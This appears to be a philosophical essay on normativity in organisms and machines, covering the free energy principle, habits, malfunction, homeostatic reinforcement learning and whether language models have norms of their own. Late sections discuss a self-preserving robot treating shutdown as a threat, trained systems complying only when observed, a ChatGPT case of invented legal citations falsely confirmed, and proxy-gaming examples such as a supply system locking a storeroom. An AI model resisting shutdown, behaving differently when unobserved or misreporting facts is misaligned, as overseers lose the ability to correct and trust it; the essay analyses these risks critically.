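Nave's main target is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed first as a theory of the brain and then of living things in general. Her later book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025), is an extended critique of the idea that a living system survives by keeping to the same "most likely" pattern of activity.

The principle starts from the observation that an organism spends far more time in some states than in others. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics* (2020) describes an organism's characteristic condition as a probability distribution, which gives the chance of finding the organism in each state at a random moment. The distribution stays constant while energy flows through the organism, so physicists call it a nonequilibrium steady state. The surprisal of a state $x$ is

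$$-\ln p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of that state. Improbable states have high surprisal. Free energy is a related quantity that is never lower than surprisal, so an organism that keeps its free energy low also keeps to states that are probable for it.

Suppose that a mammal's temperature varies around $\mu = 37$°C in a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.3°C. The surprisal at 37.9°C is then 4.5 higher than at 37°C. Random disturbances of strength $D$ would spread the temperature out over time, and the distribution can stay the same only if the animal's regulation pulls the temperature back at the average rate

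$$\dot{x} = -\frac{D}{\sigma^2}(x - \mu)$$

This is regulation towards a target, in which the pull towards 37°C compensates for the tendency to spread randomly. States become gradually less probable further from 37°C, with no sharp boundary.

If we read this as an account of norms, it faces Canguilhem's objection to statistical norms, since a damaged liver is the expected state for the fish in the polluted lake. Taking the probabilities only from healthy fish would require a separate standard of health.

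Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, in *Laying down a forking path* (2022), object that a system in a steady state has no history. By history they mean changes in what a system is able to do, including the appearance of new variables and new laws of change. A woman who learns to drive at forty has not returned to a state that she visits at a regular rate. They consider two ways in which a defender might make room for her:

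- The defender could treat her whole life as one long steady state, within which she switches between established routines. They answer that everything people do would then be routine, statistically speaking.
- The defender could require a steady state only within each period of her life. They answer that the principle would then not explain what triggers the change from one period to the next, or which norms regulate it.

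They go further and argue that adaptivity is incompatible with a steady state. On their view, an organism can turn away from the limit of viability only by changing its own parameters or its relation to its surroundings, and this changes the laws that govern it. That seems too strong, because modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a parameter or a variable. If we count the positions of the homeostat's switches as part of its state, a single set of rules describes the machine even while it searches for a new setting. We can treat the methyl groups on a bacterium's receptors the same way. Growth and learning are better evidence for their case, because a growing animal does not return to its earlier states even if the rules of its growth never change.

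One reply from defenders of the principle is that its assumptions need to hold only locally, over some relevant timescale. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) calls this a fair point, while accepting that most interesting self-organising systems depend heavily on their past. The reply is reasonable for a mammal's temperature over a week, but for an embryo the choice of timescale can decide whether the principle applies. Nave objects that the right timescale can't just be whichever one makes the principle true.

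*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) denies that the principle in its most general form assumes a steady state. It adds that even at steady state, part of the system's motion is path-dependent. This second point seems to rest on an ambiguity in the term "path-dependent". The paper uses it for motion that circulates among equally probable states without changing their probabilities, whereas Di Paolo and his colleagues use it for changes in what is possible.

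The more promising reply is to apply the free energy principle to whole paths instead of states. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) conjectures that this would restore the principle's explanatory power, and Friston and colleagues work out such a version in a paper that Pagnoni comments on. A path from caterpillar to butterfly can be the expected one even though the insect never returns to its starting point. The principle would then resemble homeorhesis, and we would again have to ask what makes the expected path the right one.

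### Habits that keep themselves going

All these proposals concern an organism's persistence. Habits may be a source of other norms, because a habit can maintain itself roughly as a metabolism does. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare a habit to a riverbed. Water flows where the bed is deepest and so deepens it further. Similarly, acting on a habit strengthens the nerves, muscles and surroundings that make the next repetition more likely.

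In 2014, Egbert and Barandiaran simulated this with a robot whose controller records how the robot's sensing and movement change in each situation it passes through. When the robot returns to a similar situation, it tends to repeat the recorded movement, and the repetition strengthens the record. Records of situations that the robot stops revisiting lose their influence. Under some conditions, the robot settled into self-sustaining patterns of behaviour that depended on its body and surroundings as well as on the controller.

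An invented example with one variable shows where the boundary and the tendency are. Let $s$ be the strength of a habit, which fades by a tenth a day and grows by 1 unit with each repetition. The person repeats the habit more often when it is stronger:

$$\dot{s} = \frac{2s^2}{64 + s^2} - 0.1s$$

The first term is the number of repetitions a day. At $s = 16$, the person repeats the habit 1.6 times a day, which exactly offsets the fading. Another equilibrium, at $s = 4$, is unstable: above it the habit returns to 16, and below it the habit dies out. If the person cannot repeat the habit at all, its strength falls from 16 to 4 in about 14 days, so the habit would survive a ten-day holiday but not a month in hospital.

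The boundary here is a strength of 4, the tendency is to fade, and the repetitions compensate for it. The equation has the same general form as the one for Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell, but it contains nothing about whether the person lives or dies.

Self-maintenance can't be enough for a norm that matters to the person. Nobody ought to bite their nails just because the habit would otherwise disappear. Barandiaran and Rama agree that a single habit "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". On their view, an agent's norms come from a web of interdependent habits that make up the agent's identity. A cook's way of chopping, for example, supports her way of preparing dinner, which supports her habit of inviting friends. The boundary not to be crossed is the point at which the web can no longer hold together, and the tendencies to be compensated are that habits fade and interfere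 with each other.

### Can a harmful habit be normal?

To say whether a habit is working as it should, we need an account of malfunction. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, derives one from the normative field, which he now applies to the parts of an organism. A part functions normally when its effects correlate positively with the field, and it can fail in different ways:

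- It is **subfunctional** if it changes things in the right direction but too slowly.
- It is **malfunctional** if its effects do not correlate positively with the field.
- It is **nonfunctional** if it does nothing, or nothing that affects what the field requires.

Suppose a patient's blood glucose has to fall by 2 mM an hour. A treatment that lowers it by only 1 mM an hour is subfunctional, one that raises it is malfunctional, and one that leaves it unchanged is nonfunctional. The standard is a rate, so this account of malfunction is based on tendencies, although the normative field still depends on which states the organism can survive.

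Barandiaran offers an account of malfunction as an alternative to that of Saborido, Moreno and Mossio. They hold that a malfunctioning part satisfies the basic norms that make it part of the organism but breaks the norms by which the organism regulates it. Barandiaran thinks that malfunction doesn't require two conflicting levels of norms, and that their account leaves out some standard cases.

Suppose a smoking habit follows the equation above and has weakened to a strength of 3. It will die out if left alone, but one extra cigarette about every 18 days would be enough to save it. If we calculate a normative field for the habit alone, the field points towards smoking, so lighting up is the right thing to do by the habit's norms. In the field for the smoker's body, the same cigarette is malfunctional because it damages his lungs.

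Barandiaran can avoid saying that the cigarette has a function in the habit because, like Christensen and Bickhard, he defines a part's function by how the other parts of a self-maintaining system depend on it. A lone habit has no other parts, so, like the candle flame, it can maintain itself without any of its parts having a function. A harmful habit can therefore meet its own standard by persisting, but that standard is not the smoker's.

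The definition works less well when other habits have formed around the harmful one. Suppose a man drinks heavily, works in a bar and sees his friends only when they drink together. If he stopped, he would lose much of his way of life, so the rest of his web of habits does depend on his drinking. Barandiaran could reply that the web also depends on a working liver, and that over the years the drinking will destroy both the liver and the web.

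Some harmful webs of habits don't endanger the body. A man might arrange his work, shopping and evenings so that he never has to meet anyone. These habits support one another, and he may live to ninety. If we judge him only by whether his habits support one another, nothing is wrong with him. If we think he is badly off, it is probably because he also wants company and his habits keep him from getting it. To describe his trouble, we need to consider his goals as well as his habits, and to allow that an agent's own norms can conflict.

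### Goals and the A-not-B error

Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as "second-order constraints". They mean that goals channel behaviour, as organisational constraints channel chemical processes, rather than set limits it must stay within. A goal shapes how a person's habits and skills work together. Barandiaran and Rama picture a goal as an attractor, a state towards which a system tends from many starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. The ball rolls on an elastic blanket, so its movement also changes the slopes ahead of it. A prohibition such as "do not fall down" is a repellor, a state that behaviour tends away from.

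If a goal were only an attractor, nobody could ever fail, because wherever an agent ended up would count as its goal. They point out that the ultimate goal of every living thing would then be to die. They therefore let the attractor dissolve once the agent reaches the goal, and they add requirements for the whole course of an action:

1. The goal has to start shaping the behaviour, or the behaviour does not count as directed at it. Someone who happens to find a 50-euro note was not walking down the street to find it.
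2. The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. A walker adjusts to the wind and takes a different road if the usual one is closed.
3. Success or failure must make a difference to what the agent does next. After a failure it might adjust its method, try a different one or give up and pursue something else.

In this account, the agent compensates for anything that would carry it away from the goal. The standard is the condition that satisfies the goal, and the closest thing to a boundary is a repellor.

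The main example is an error that infants make between about 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy at place A at least three times while the infant watches, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy at place B, again in full view. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. The error becomes more likely the more often the infant has searched at A. The delay needed to produce the error also increases with age, from about 3 seconds at eight months to about 5 seconds at ten months.

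Barandiaran and Rama follow the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who attribute the error to the same processes that produce a successful reach. The infant's repeated movements have created an attractor at A. Seeing the adult hide the toy has created another attractor at B, but this one fades during the delay. Several experiments support this explanation. Infants do not make the error reliably when they only have to look, and they do much better if they stand up for the search at B after sitting for the searches at A. In another experiment, the infants moved to the opposite side of the table after searching at A. They kept searching on their left, where B now was, and found the toy.

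Reaching for A is a success for the habit, whose only goal is its own repetition, but a failure for the infant who wants the toy. Barandiaran and Rama locate the error in this lack of coordination between the habit's goal and the infant's. In their hierarchy, each goal serves a higher one, up to maintaining the whole web of habits, but an infant's web of habits seems unlikely to depend on this toy. The infant's own behaviour is a better reason to treat the toy as the goal. Infants who search in the wrong place look at the people around them more often, as if they had expected something else, and they usually search correctly after several more trials. Barandiaran and Rama found little published evidence about what infants do immediately after the error, and rely on experimenters who told them that some infants then search at B.

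They also cite the view that infants need to make such errors to develop flexible behaviour. If so, a mistaken reach can still be part of normal development over a longer period.

The same approach can describe some conflicts in mental illness, though it does not settle them. Barandiaran and Rama mention a person who compulsively rechecks a locked door. They treat this as blind repetition without a goal, because the checking continues even though the door is locked. But the person may be trying to feel certain, and may never feel it. The checking would then be a failed attempt to reach a goal, and it would compete with other goals, such as getting to work.

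### Norms that belong to a practice

Mojica (2021), in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, doubts that self-maintenance can account for all norms, even if we extend it from bodies to webs of habits. Enactivists hold that people follow social norms to maintain their social identities. Mojica objects that this leaves unclear how individuals whose basic concern is to maintain themselves could act on norms that are not their own, or take part in genuinely social interactions. People also acquire habits that do not affect what constitutes them as individuals.

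She proposes separating the agent's point of view from the standard for evaluating what the agent does. On her account, an interaction is normative if an agent with a point of view establishes it and the interaction is part of a self-maintaining system. That system, which may or may not be the agent, provides the standard.

A queue, for example, persists only as long as most people join at the back. Someone who pushes in gets served sooner without risking her body or her identity, but she does wrong by the standard of the queue. The boundary is the point at which so many people push in that the queue turns into a crowd. People tend to push in once they have seen others do it, and complaints and dirty looks compensate for this tendency.

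This explains how a norm can apply to someone whose own persistence does not depend on it, but it also makes norms very common. A protection racket also maintains itself, using the money it collects from shopkeepers to pay the men who threaten them. A shopkeeper who refuses to pay has broken the racket's norm, but we would not say she has made a mistake. We can use Mojica's distinction to say whose standard she has failed to meet, but whether she has any reason to meet it is a separate question, as it was for the oncologist and the cancer cell.

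## Artificial agents: designed regulation and norms of their own

Engineers can make a machine regulate almost any quantity they choose. They have built or simulated machines that keep internal variables within limits, learn which actions correct a drift, and prepare for drifts before they begin. The norms in these machines seem to be derived, since someone chose the limits and targets. Some researchers want to build machines with intrinsic norms, and philosophers have begun to ask whether language models might already have them.

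### The robot with inverted vision

In 1962 the psychologist J. G. Taylor described a man who gradually adapted to wearing goggles that swapped left and right. Di Paolo simulated a simple version of this in 2000. His robot had two wheels, a light sensor on each side, and a small network of artificial neurons connecting the sensors to the wheels. The strengths of a neuron's incoming connections changed only when its activity crossed an upper or lower limit, and they kept changing until the activity was back within the limits.

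Di Paolo produced the network by artificial evolution, in which a program generates many networks, keeps those that score best and varies them over many generations. Networks scored well if they brought the robot to a series of lights and kept their neurons within the limits. The robot's vision was normal during evolution. Di Paolo then swapped the two sensors. The robot steered away from the lights, its neurons crossed their limits and its connections began to change. After a long time, it approached lights again.

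The design follows Ashby's homeostat, with neural activity as the essential variable. It worked because evolution had linked the two parts of the score, so the neurons tended to settle when the robot approached lights. Nothing else in the robot favoured lights. If its neurons had settled while it was circling in the dark, the connections would have stopped changing and it would have kept circling. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) builds on this model and examines whether neural activity leaving its limits could also help an already adapted agent switch between behaviours.

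### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Di Paolo's robot changed its connections until something worked. Reinforcement learning is more systematic. A program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to choose actions that bring a high total. A programmer usually decides what earns a reward, such as winning a game. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed calculating the reward from the state of the learner's body.

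They describe the body's internal state as a point $H = (h_1, \dots, h_N)$, where each $h_i$ is a regulated quantity such as glucose or temperature. The set point $H^*$ is the ideal state. The drive $D$ is the distance between the two:

$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}$$

The constants $n$ and $m$ determine how heavily large deviations count. With $n = m = 2$, the drive is ordinary straight-line distance. If an action changes the internal state by $K$, for example by adding glucose, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

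$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

An imaginary animal has a set point of 10 for both energy and water, with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. When only one quantity is off target, the drive is the square of the deviation.

| Energy | Water | Food eaten | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
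| 6 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 22.6 | 16.5 | 6.1 |

Two units of food are worth three times as much to the animal at 6 as at 8, and are a punishment when it is full. A larger meal is worth more until it takes the animal past the set point. Thirst roughly halves the value of the food. Keramati and Gutkin show that the model reproduces effects like these if $n > m > 1$, and they cite experiments in which rats worked harder for larger portions. They chose this condition to fit known behaviour, so the match is not a strong test of the model.

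This reward depends on changes, not on states. An animal that stays at an energy of 6 and one that stays at 10 both receive a reward of 0 at every step. But over time, pursuing these rewards also keeps the animal near its set point, provided that later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning usually arranges this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $D_t$ is the drive at step $t$, each reward is $r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$, and adding up the discounted rewards gives

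$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The animal can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so it maximises its discounted reward by minimising the discounted sum of its future deviations. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for continuous time. Without discounting, the rewards over any period add up to the starting drive minus the final one, so an animal that nearly starved before it ate would earn as much reward as one that ate at once. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

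The equations contain a target but no lethal limit. Suppose the animal dies if its energy falls to 4. Its energy is now 7, which gives a drive of 9. It can stay at 7 for a total reward of 0, or make a journey that lowers its energy to 4 for one step and then restores it to 10 permanently. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the journey scores $(9 - 36) + 0.9 \times 36 = 5.4$, so the learner prefers the plan that kills it. A modeller can prevent this by ending the simulated life at 4, so that the learner never collects the later reward. The modeller adds this boundary separately, since it does not follow from the drive.

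The model is better at compensating for tendencies that have not yet begun. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. In a simulation, 500 artificial agents could either warm up or do nothing in response to the cue. They gradually learned to warm up because this kept their temperature closer to the set point over the following day. Unlike in Khan's simulation of allostasis, the set point never moved, so an agent can anticipate a need without a changing target.

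*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) extends the approach to feeding over long periods, using a neural network to learn the behaviour. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) reviews ways to give artificial agents a counterpart to interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition. The regulated variables could include a robot's charge, the heat in its motors or its uncertainty. They count as interoceptive only if they affect what the machine does, so a battery level that is merely displayed does not count.

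Each variable in Candia-Rivera's framework has a preferred range instead of a single set point. The reward at each step is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda c_H$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the task, $c_H$ is the cost of leaving the preferred ranges, and $\lambda$ determines how much that cost matters. He suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal instability. Subtraction alone can't guarantee that. If overheating costs 5, $\lambda$ is 1 and the task pays 8, a robot that carries on overheating still gains 3. The cost would have to grow without limit near the danger point, or the designer would have to add a separate rule, such as a control barrier function.

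### Whose norms are they?

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a machine evaluates its own behaviour and whether its criteria for success come from the machine itself. A program that learns to classify photographs from human labels meets neither condition, because the labels are its only measure of success. A homeostatic learner evaluates its behaviour as it acts, counting a fall in drive as a success, but its programmer chose the set points. If the programmer changed the learner's energy target from 10 to 3, it would learn to starve itself as skilfully as it had learned to eat.

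In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) set strict conditions for a machine to have goals of its own. Their first design principle is that the system must generate its own identity, as a cell does by producing itself. Their second is that it must actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability. They deliberately left open where this limit comes from, so that researchers could set it themselves and study regulation separately. Di Paolo's robot meets the second principle in this weaker sense, but not the first.

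They argue for the first principle by comparing robots with organisms. A robot that runs out of power is still the same robot, whereas an organism that stops its activity usually ceases to exist. They also imagine adding a rule that a robot moving on a table must stay on one side. An experimenter can count each crossing as a failure, but crossing makes no difference to the robot.

Froese and Ziemke call satisfying the first principle "the hard problem of enactive AI". Engineers would have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself, instead of building the agent. Such an agent would also have a practical advantage, because it would rebuild its regulators along with everything else. Ordinary homeostatic machines protect certain variables but not the mechanism that regulates them. Di Paolo's robot, for example, could bring its neurons back within their limits, but it could not have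 repaired the rule that changed its connections.

In their view, the first principle rules out both direct design and artificial evolution, because each lets a designer specify the agent from outside. This seems too strict. If chemists assembled a working cell molecule by molecule, it would then have to rebuild itself like any other cell, so on the organisational account its norms would be intrinsic, as would those of an animal's accidental double. Whether a machine has intrinsic norms depends on how it keeps itself going now, and present-day robots rely on people for that.

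A more permissive version of the organisational view looks for self-maintenance in behaviour. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) accepts that physically self-producing machines have proved difficult to build, and recommends robots whose patterns of sensing and movement sustain themselves. Egbert and Barandiaran's habit-forming robot is an example. They wrote the rule that repetition strengthens a movement, but did not choose which movements would last. The standard set by a particular habit therefore comes partly from the robot's own history. The robot's ownership of that standard is still rather weak, because the robot stays intact when the habit fades.

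The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose machines that regulate their own condition and have self-preservation as an overarching goal. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they observe that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. Soft materials with built-in sensors would make such a robot easier to damage than a metal one, but would also give it much more information about its body.

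Under this proposal, the limit is a physical property of the robot rather than a number somebody chose, like the energy target of 10. Engineers have to discover the force that tears a silicone skin, just as an experimenter has to discover the temperature at which a cell bursts. But fragility alone is not enough, since a wine glass is fragile and has no norms. The robot also has to respond to strain before it tears, and somebody would have to program it to do so, or at least to treat tearing as bad. On the strict view, it would also have to regrow its skin, because a robot that needs a technician to patch it does not maintain itself.

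### Do language models have norms of their own?

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and developers then train it further to give the kinds of answers they want. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) examine whether models like those behind ChatGPT are autonomous agents. They use a definition of agency that Barandiaran helped develop, which requires what they call individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry.

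Individuality requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself. A language model depends on people and computers to produce and sustain it. It is hard to say whether the individual would be the text that the model is processing, the trained network, or the hardware, which runs the same way whether or not it is processing anything. In the basic design, a conversation leaves no trace in the network after it ends.

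Normativity requires that a system risk breaking down unless it acts, and that it be sensitive to this risk. Nothing in a language model decays because it gives a bad answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce a measure of error, but the developers chose that measure, and it is not part of the model's activity when it answers a question. Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that models often repeat a mistake until somebody asks them to check, even though they can find it once asked.

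Barandiaran and Almendros themselves note that developers now train "reasoning" models to evaluate their own intermediate steps, which weakens their point about mistakes. For the same reason, Rafiee and Sutton seem to go too far when they write that language models cannot evaluate their outputs without external signals. A model that finds and corrects a wrong sign in its calculation is evaluating its work in at least a functional sense. But the standard it applies is not its own. The sign is wrong by the rules of arithmetic, and the model checks for such errors because its developers rewarded correct answers.

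The remaining condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system itself to be the source of its interaction with the world. A plain chatbot does nothing until it receives a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a model meets this condition more fully when software lets it make plans, use tools and read its own notes. Such systems can now carry out long tasks after a single instruction, so calling them merely reactive is less accurate than it used to be. They could still do most of the work without having norms of their own, much as an autopilot can fly a plane for hours to a destination that somebody else entered.

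Companies withdraw language models that perform badly, but this does not show that a model has something at stake. A stored model does not run down while nobody uses it, and the company decides whether to keep it, just as a cook keeps a knife only as long as it cuts well.

Under the selected-effect account, by contrast, a model's disposition to answer questions truthfully might have a function, because training strengthens dispositions that led to good scores, much as natural selection favours useful traits. The model would then malfunction when it made something up. This would give us a standard for assessing the model's parts that did not depend on what any particular user wanted, but it would not show that malfunctioning is bad for the model, just as the account does not show this for animals.

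Barandiaran and Almendros allow norms to arise from a self-sustaining network of habits, without requiring a metabolism, so in principle a software agent could have norms. For example, an agent might keep a file of notes and shorten it whenever it becomes too long. The note "check the calendar first" would survive only if the agent kept using it and copying it into the new version. The habit would tend to disappear, and the agent's use of it would compensate for that tendency. But one such note would not be enough, just as a single habit is not enough for a person. The agent would need a whole network of them, and would have to regulate its behaviour to sustain that network.

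They conclude that a language model is an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can hold a conversation without having purposes of its own. Its answers have a purposeful structure because it learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes. This seems right about intrinsic norms, at least for the models and surrounding software they describe. Their conclusion doesn't imply that the models are harmless or unintelligent, and they criticise people who underestimate language models by dismissing them as simple statistical tools.

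### Feeling and moral status

Man and Damasio expect their vulnerable machines to have something equivalent to feelings. In their view, feelings in living things are how the condition of the body appears in the mind. Hunger and pain inform an animal about its state and motivate it to act. A machine that regulated its own fragile body might, under certain conditions, come to evaluate its behaviour in a similar way.

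Candia-Rivera recommends much the same regulation but does not draw this conclusion. He writes that artificial systems have no "existential concern or lived significance", and that their internal variables are computational stand-ins for what matters to an organism. He uses terms from research on consciousness only to describe how a system behaves and monitors itself.

Drive reduction can't be enough for feeling, because anyone can do the calculation in the table above on paper, and working out a drive of 16 this way doesn't make anything hungry. Man and Damasio could reply that the calculation has to control a real body with something to lose, but a bacterium meets that requirement, and few people think it feels hunger. So even regulation together with intrinsic norms seems insufficient, and a theory of feeling has to add something else, such as a nervous system or a particular way of processing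 information. If computers could have this additional feature, feeling might not even require a body.

Even if language models lack intrinsic norms, we can't infer from this alone that they lack feelings. The inference also requires the premise that feeling depends on having a life to maintain. Many enactivists accept this premise, but someone who thinks that feeling depends only on how a system processes information will reject it. Barandiaran and Almendros report wide agreement among academics that language models are not sentient, but their own argument is about agency.

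If a soft robot could suffer, we would need a good reason to damage it, and perhaps also to build it, since its designers would have made it vulnerable on purpose. Some philosophers don't think moral status requires feeling. Paul Taylor argued in the 1980s that every living thing deserves moral consideration because it has a good of its own. By extension, a machine that truly produced itself might deserve consideration even if it felt nothing. But Taylor's argument also applies to every bacterium, which many people find hard to accept.

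### Prohibitions or ranges?

People who use AI systems mostly want them to follow derived norms, such as not inventing evidence or disclosing private messages. Designers could try to give a system limits it will not cross for any gain, or they could have it keep several quantities within suitable ranges.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that only limits of the first kind are real norms, and that language models cannot hold them. The argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a single score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

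1. A system governed by a norm treats some actions as impermissible, however much it would gain from them.
2. The training method has to combine truthfulness, politeness, safety and everything else into one number.
3. Once they are combined, enough of one can outweigh a lack of another.
4. A system that only maximises this number can therefore imitate norms but not be governed by them.

According to Sarma, an infinite penalty would not solve the problem, because the system would still only be comparing scores. It needs an alarm outside the maximisation process that makes it stop. Sarma's example is a pilot who overrides an automatic pilot when the instruments contradict each other. The norms also cover more than a list of banned outputs, since "Do not assert something without evidence" applies to situations that nobody could have listed in advance. In a 2023 court case, lawyers filed a brief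 that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had said they were.

The argument shows that the training signal trades values off, but not that the trained model must do the same. When a model answers, it runs the network that training produced and does not normally calculate its score. Whether that network contains something that works as an absolute stop is an empirical question. Natural selection also acts on a single quantity, roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves, yet the humans it produced include pilots who stop when their instruments disagree.

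The first step is also too strong as a claim about norms in general. A mammal that sweats loses water to stay cool, so it constantly trades one vital quantity against another. It can't do this at a lethal limit, because no amount of water makes up for having no oxygen. Sarma's description therefore fits boundaries well, but it would exclude most of the standards by which organisms regulate themselves within them.

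In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) are more cautious about training. A system that learns from scored behaviour learns a prohibition as a penalty that applies if somebody notices the violation. Its developers can score only the behaviour they observe, so they can't use the scores to distinguish a system that always complies from one that complies only when it is likely to be observed. Training may still produce a system that always complies. Baum and colleagues recommend making violations impossible instead of relying on the system not to choose them. For example, an email assistant with no access to private messages cannot disclose them, whatever it has learned.

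A limit of this kind holds without the system having to follow a norm, but the designer has to foresee which actions to block. A limit does not distinguish between the actions it permits, so a system that maximises something may go right up to it. Prohibitions can also conflict, leaving no permitted action, and stopping is not always safe. For example, somebody still has to fly the plane when a pilot who distrusts the instruments switches off the automatic pilot.

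Ranges are meant to guard against unlimited maximising. An AI system that orders hospital supplies always has a reason to order more gloves if its goal is to have as many as possible, but not if its goal is to keep between 200 and 300 boxes in stock and there are already 250. When a system regulates several quantities, a drive function like Keramati and Gutkin's also discourages it from neglecting one for the sake of the others, because large deviations count disproportionately. In the units of the table above, two deficits of 3 give a drive of 12.7, while a single deficit of 4 gives 16.

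But a system can pursue a modest target by extreme means. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it might keep using resources to check. The hospital's system could keep its stock perfectly steady by locking the storeroom so that nurses couldn't take gloves. The number of boxes is only a proxy for what the hospital needs, and a system that regulates a bad proxy well will reliably do harm. Ranges also permit trade-offs that people may want to forbid, such as leaving one ward without gloves for a day to keep the others well supplied.

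Designers can combine fixed limits with regulation, as Ames and colleagues do in the controller that may miss its target but must never break its barrier rule. The hospital could let the system regulate the stock but give it no control over the storeroom door. The system's designers would still have to decide which harms need a fixed limit and which the system may weigh against each other.

They would also have to decide whether the machine should regulate its own condition. This is useful for a robot that must recharge itself. But if self-preservation is the robot's overarching goal, as Man and Damasio propose, being switched off is a threat, and the robot has reason to compensate for it. A machine with its own norms could be doing well by its own standard while its users were trying to stop it. Engineers who want AI systems to keep human norms therefore have a reason not to build the kind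 of agent that Froese and Ziemke describe.

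## How tendency-based norms could be measured in artificial systems

Arguments about whether a machine has norms of its own usually depend on definitions. If norms lie partly in tendencies, an engineer can also measure how a quantity in the machine drifts, how the machine responds, and what happens to it when the response fails. Researchers have proposed measures for parts of this process, but they have not agreed on a test for the whole.

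### A procedure in six steps

The following steps are a synthesis of ideas from Ashby, Di Paolo, Barandiaran and Egbert and others, not an established standard:

1. Choose the variables that the system might be regulating. Decide also what counts as the system, what counts as its surroundings, and how long to watch.
2. Disable the suspected regulation and measure how fast each variable drifts.
3. Restore the regulation and measure the drift again under the same conditions.
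4. Disturb the system in ways that neither its designer nor its training prepared it for.
5. Compare what the system does at each moment with the correction it needs.
6. Let the variable go out of range. See whether the process that regulates it stops, and whether that process can start again without help.

Take an invented cleaning robot with a battery that holds 20 units. When the engineer switches off its charging behaviour, the battery falls at 1.6 units an hour. With the behaviour on, it falls at an average of 0.1 units an hour. The fraction of the drift that the robot compensates for is

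$$C = 1 - \frac{v_{\text{on}}}{v_{\text{off}}} = 1 - \frac{0.1}{1.6} \approx 0.94$$

where $v_{\text{on}}$ and $v_{\text{off}}$ are the rates of fall with and without regulation. The robot therefore compensates for about 94 per cent of the drift. Starting from a full battery, it runs for 200 hours instead of 12.5. It still runs flat in the end, because only a score of at least 100 per cent would keep it going indefinitely. If the battery rose by 0.4 units an hour with charging on, the score would be 125 per cent, which is too much for a battery that is already full.

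The score depends on two rates, neither of which depends on why a charged battery counts as good. A bacterium whose metabolism gives it an equivalent need for stored energy could also score 94 per cent. If the robot's programmer changed its target from 15 units to 3, the robot could still score 94 per cent while staying close to a flat battery. So the score alone cannot distinguish an intrinsic norm from a designed one.

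The last step helps a little in identifying an intrinsic norm. If a hospital's ordering system lets the stock of gloves fall to zero, the software keeps running, which suggests that the nurses need the gloves and the software does not. The robot's controller stops when its battery is empty, but unlike most starved bacteria, it can start again once recharged. An engineer could make the ordering software erase itself when the gloves ran out. The software would then depend on gloves as completely as a cell depends on sugar, but only because somebody had designed it that way. To get closer to an intrinsic norm, the engineer would have to show that the regulated process also rebuilds the regulator, which is Froese and Ziemke's stricter requirement.

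### Comparing action with need

For the fifth step, Barandiaran and Egbert's definition of norm-following comes closest to an existing measure. They define it as a positive correlation between the effects of behaviour and the normative field, which is the change in conditions that a precarious system needs to recover in time. They don't specify which statistic to use, and the choice makes a large difference.

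The usual choice would be Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together around their averages. Suppose that at three successive moments a cell needs the food level to rise by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and its behaviour changes the level by −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Pearson's coefficient is then exactly 1, the highest possible value, although the cell has moved away from food every time. A better choice is

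$$R = \frac{\sum_t n_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t n_t^2 \,\sum_t b_t^2}}$$

where $n_t$ is the change needed at time $t$ and $b_t$ is the change that the behaviour produces. This leaves the averages in, and gives the same cell −0.71. A cell that always produced half the change it needed would score 1, so one would have to report the size of its response separately.

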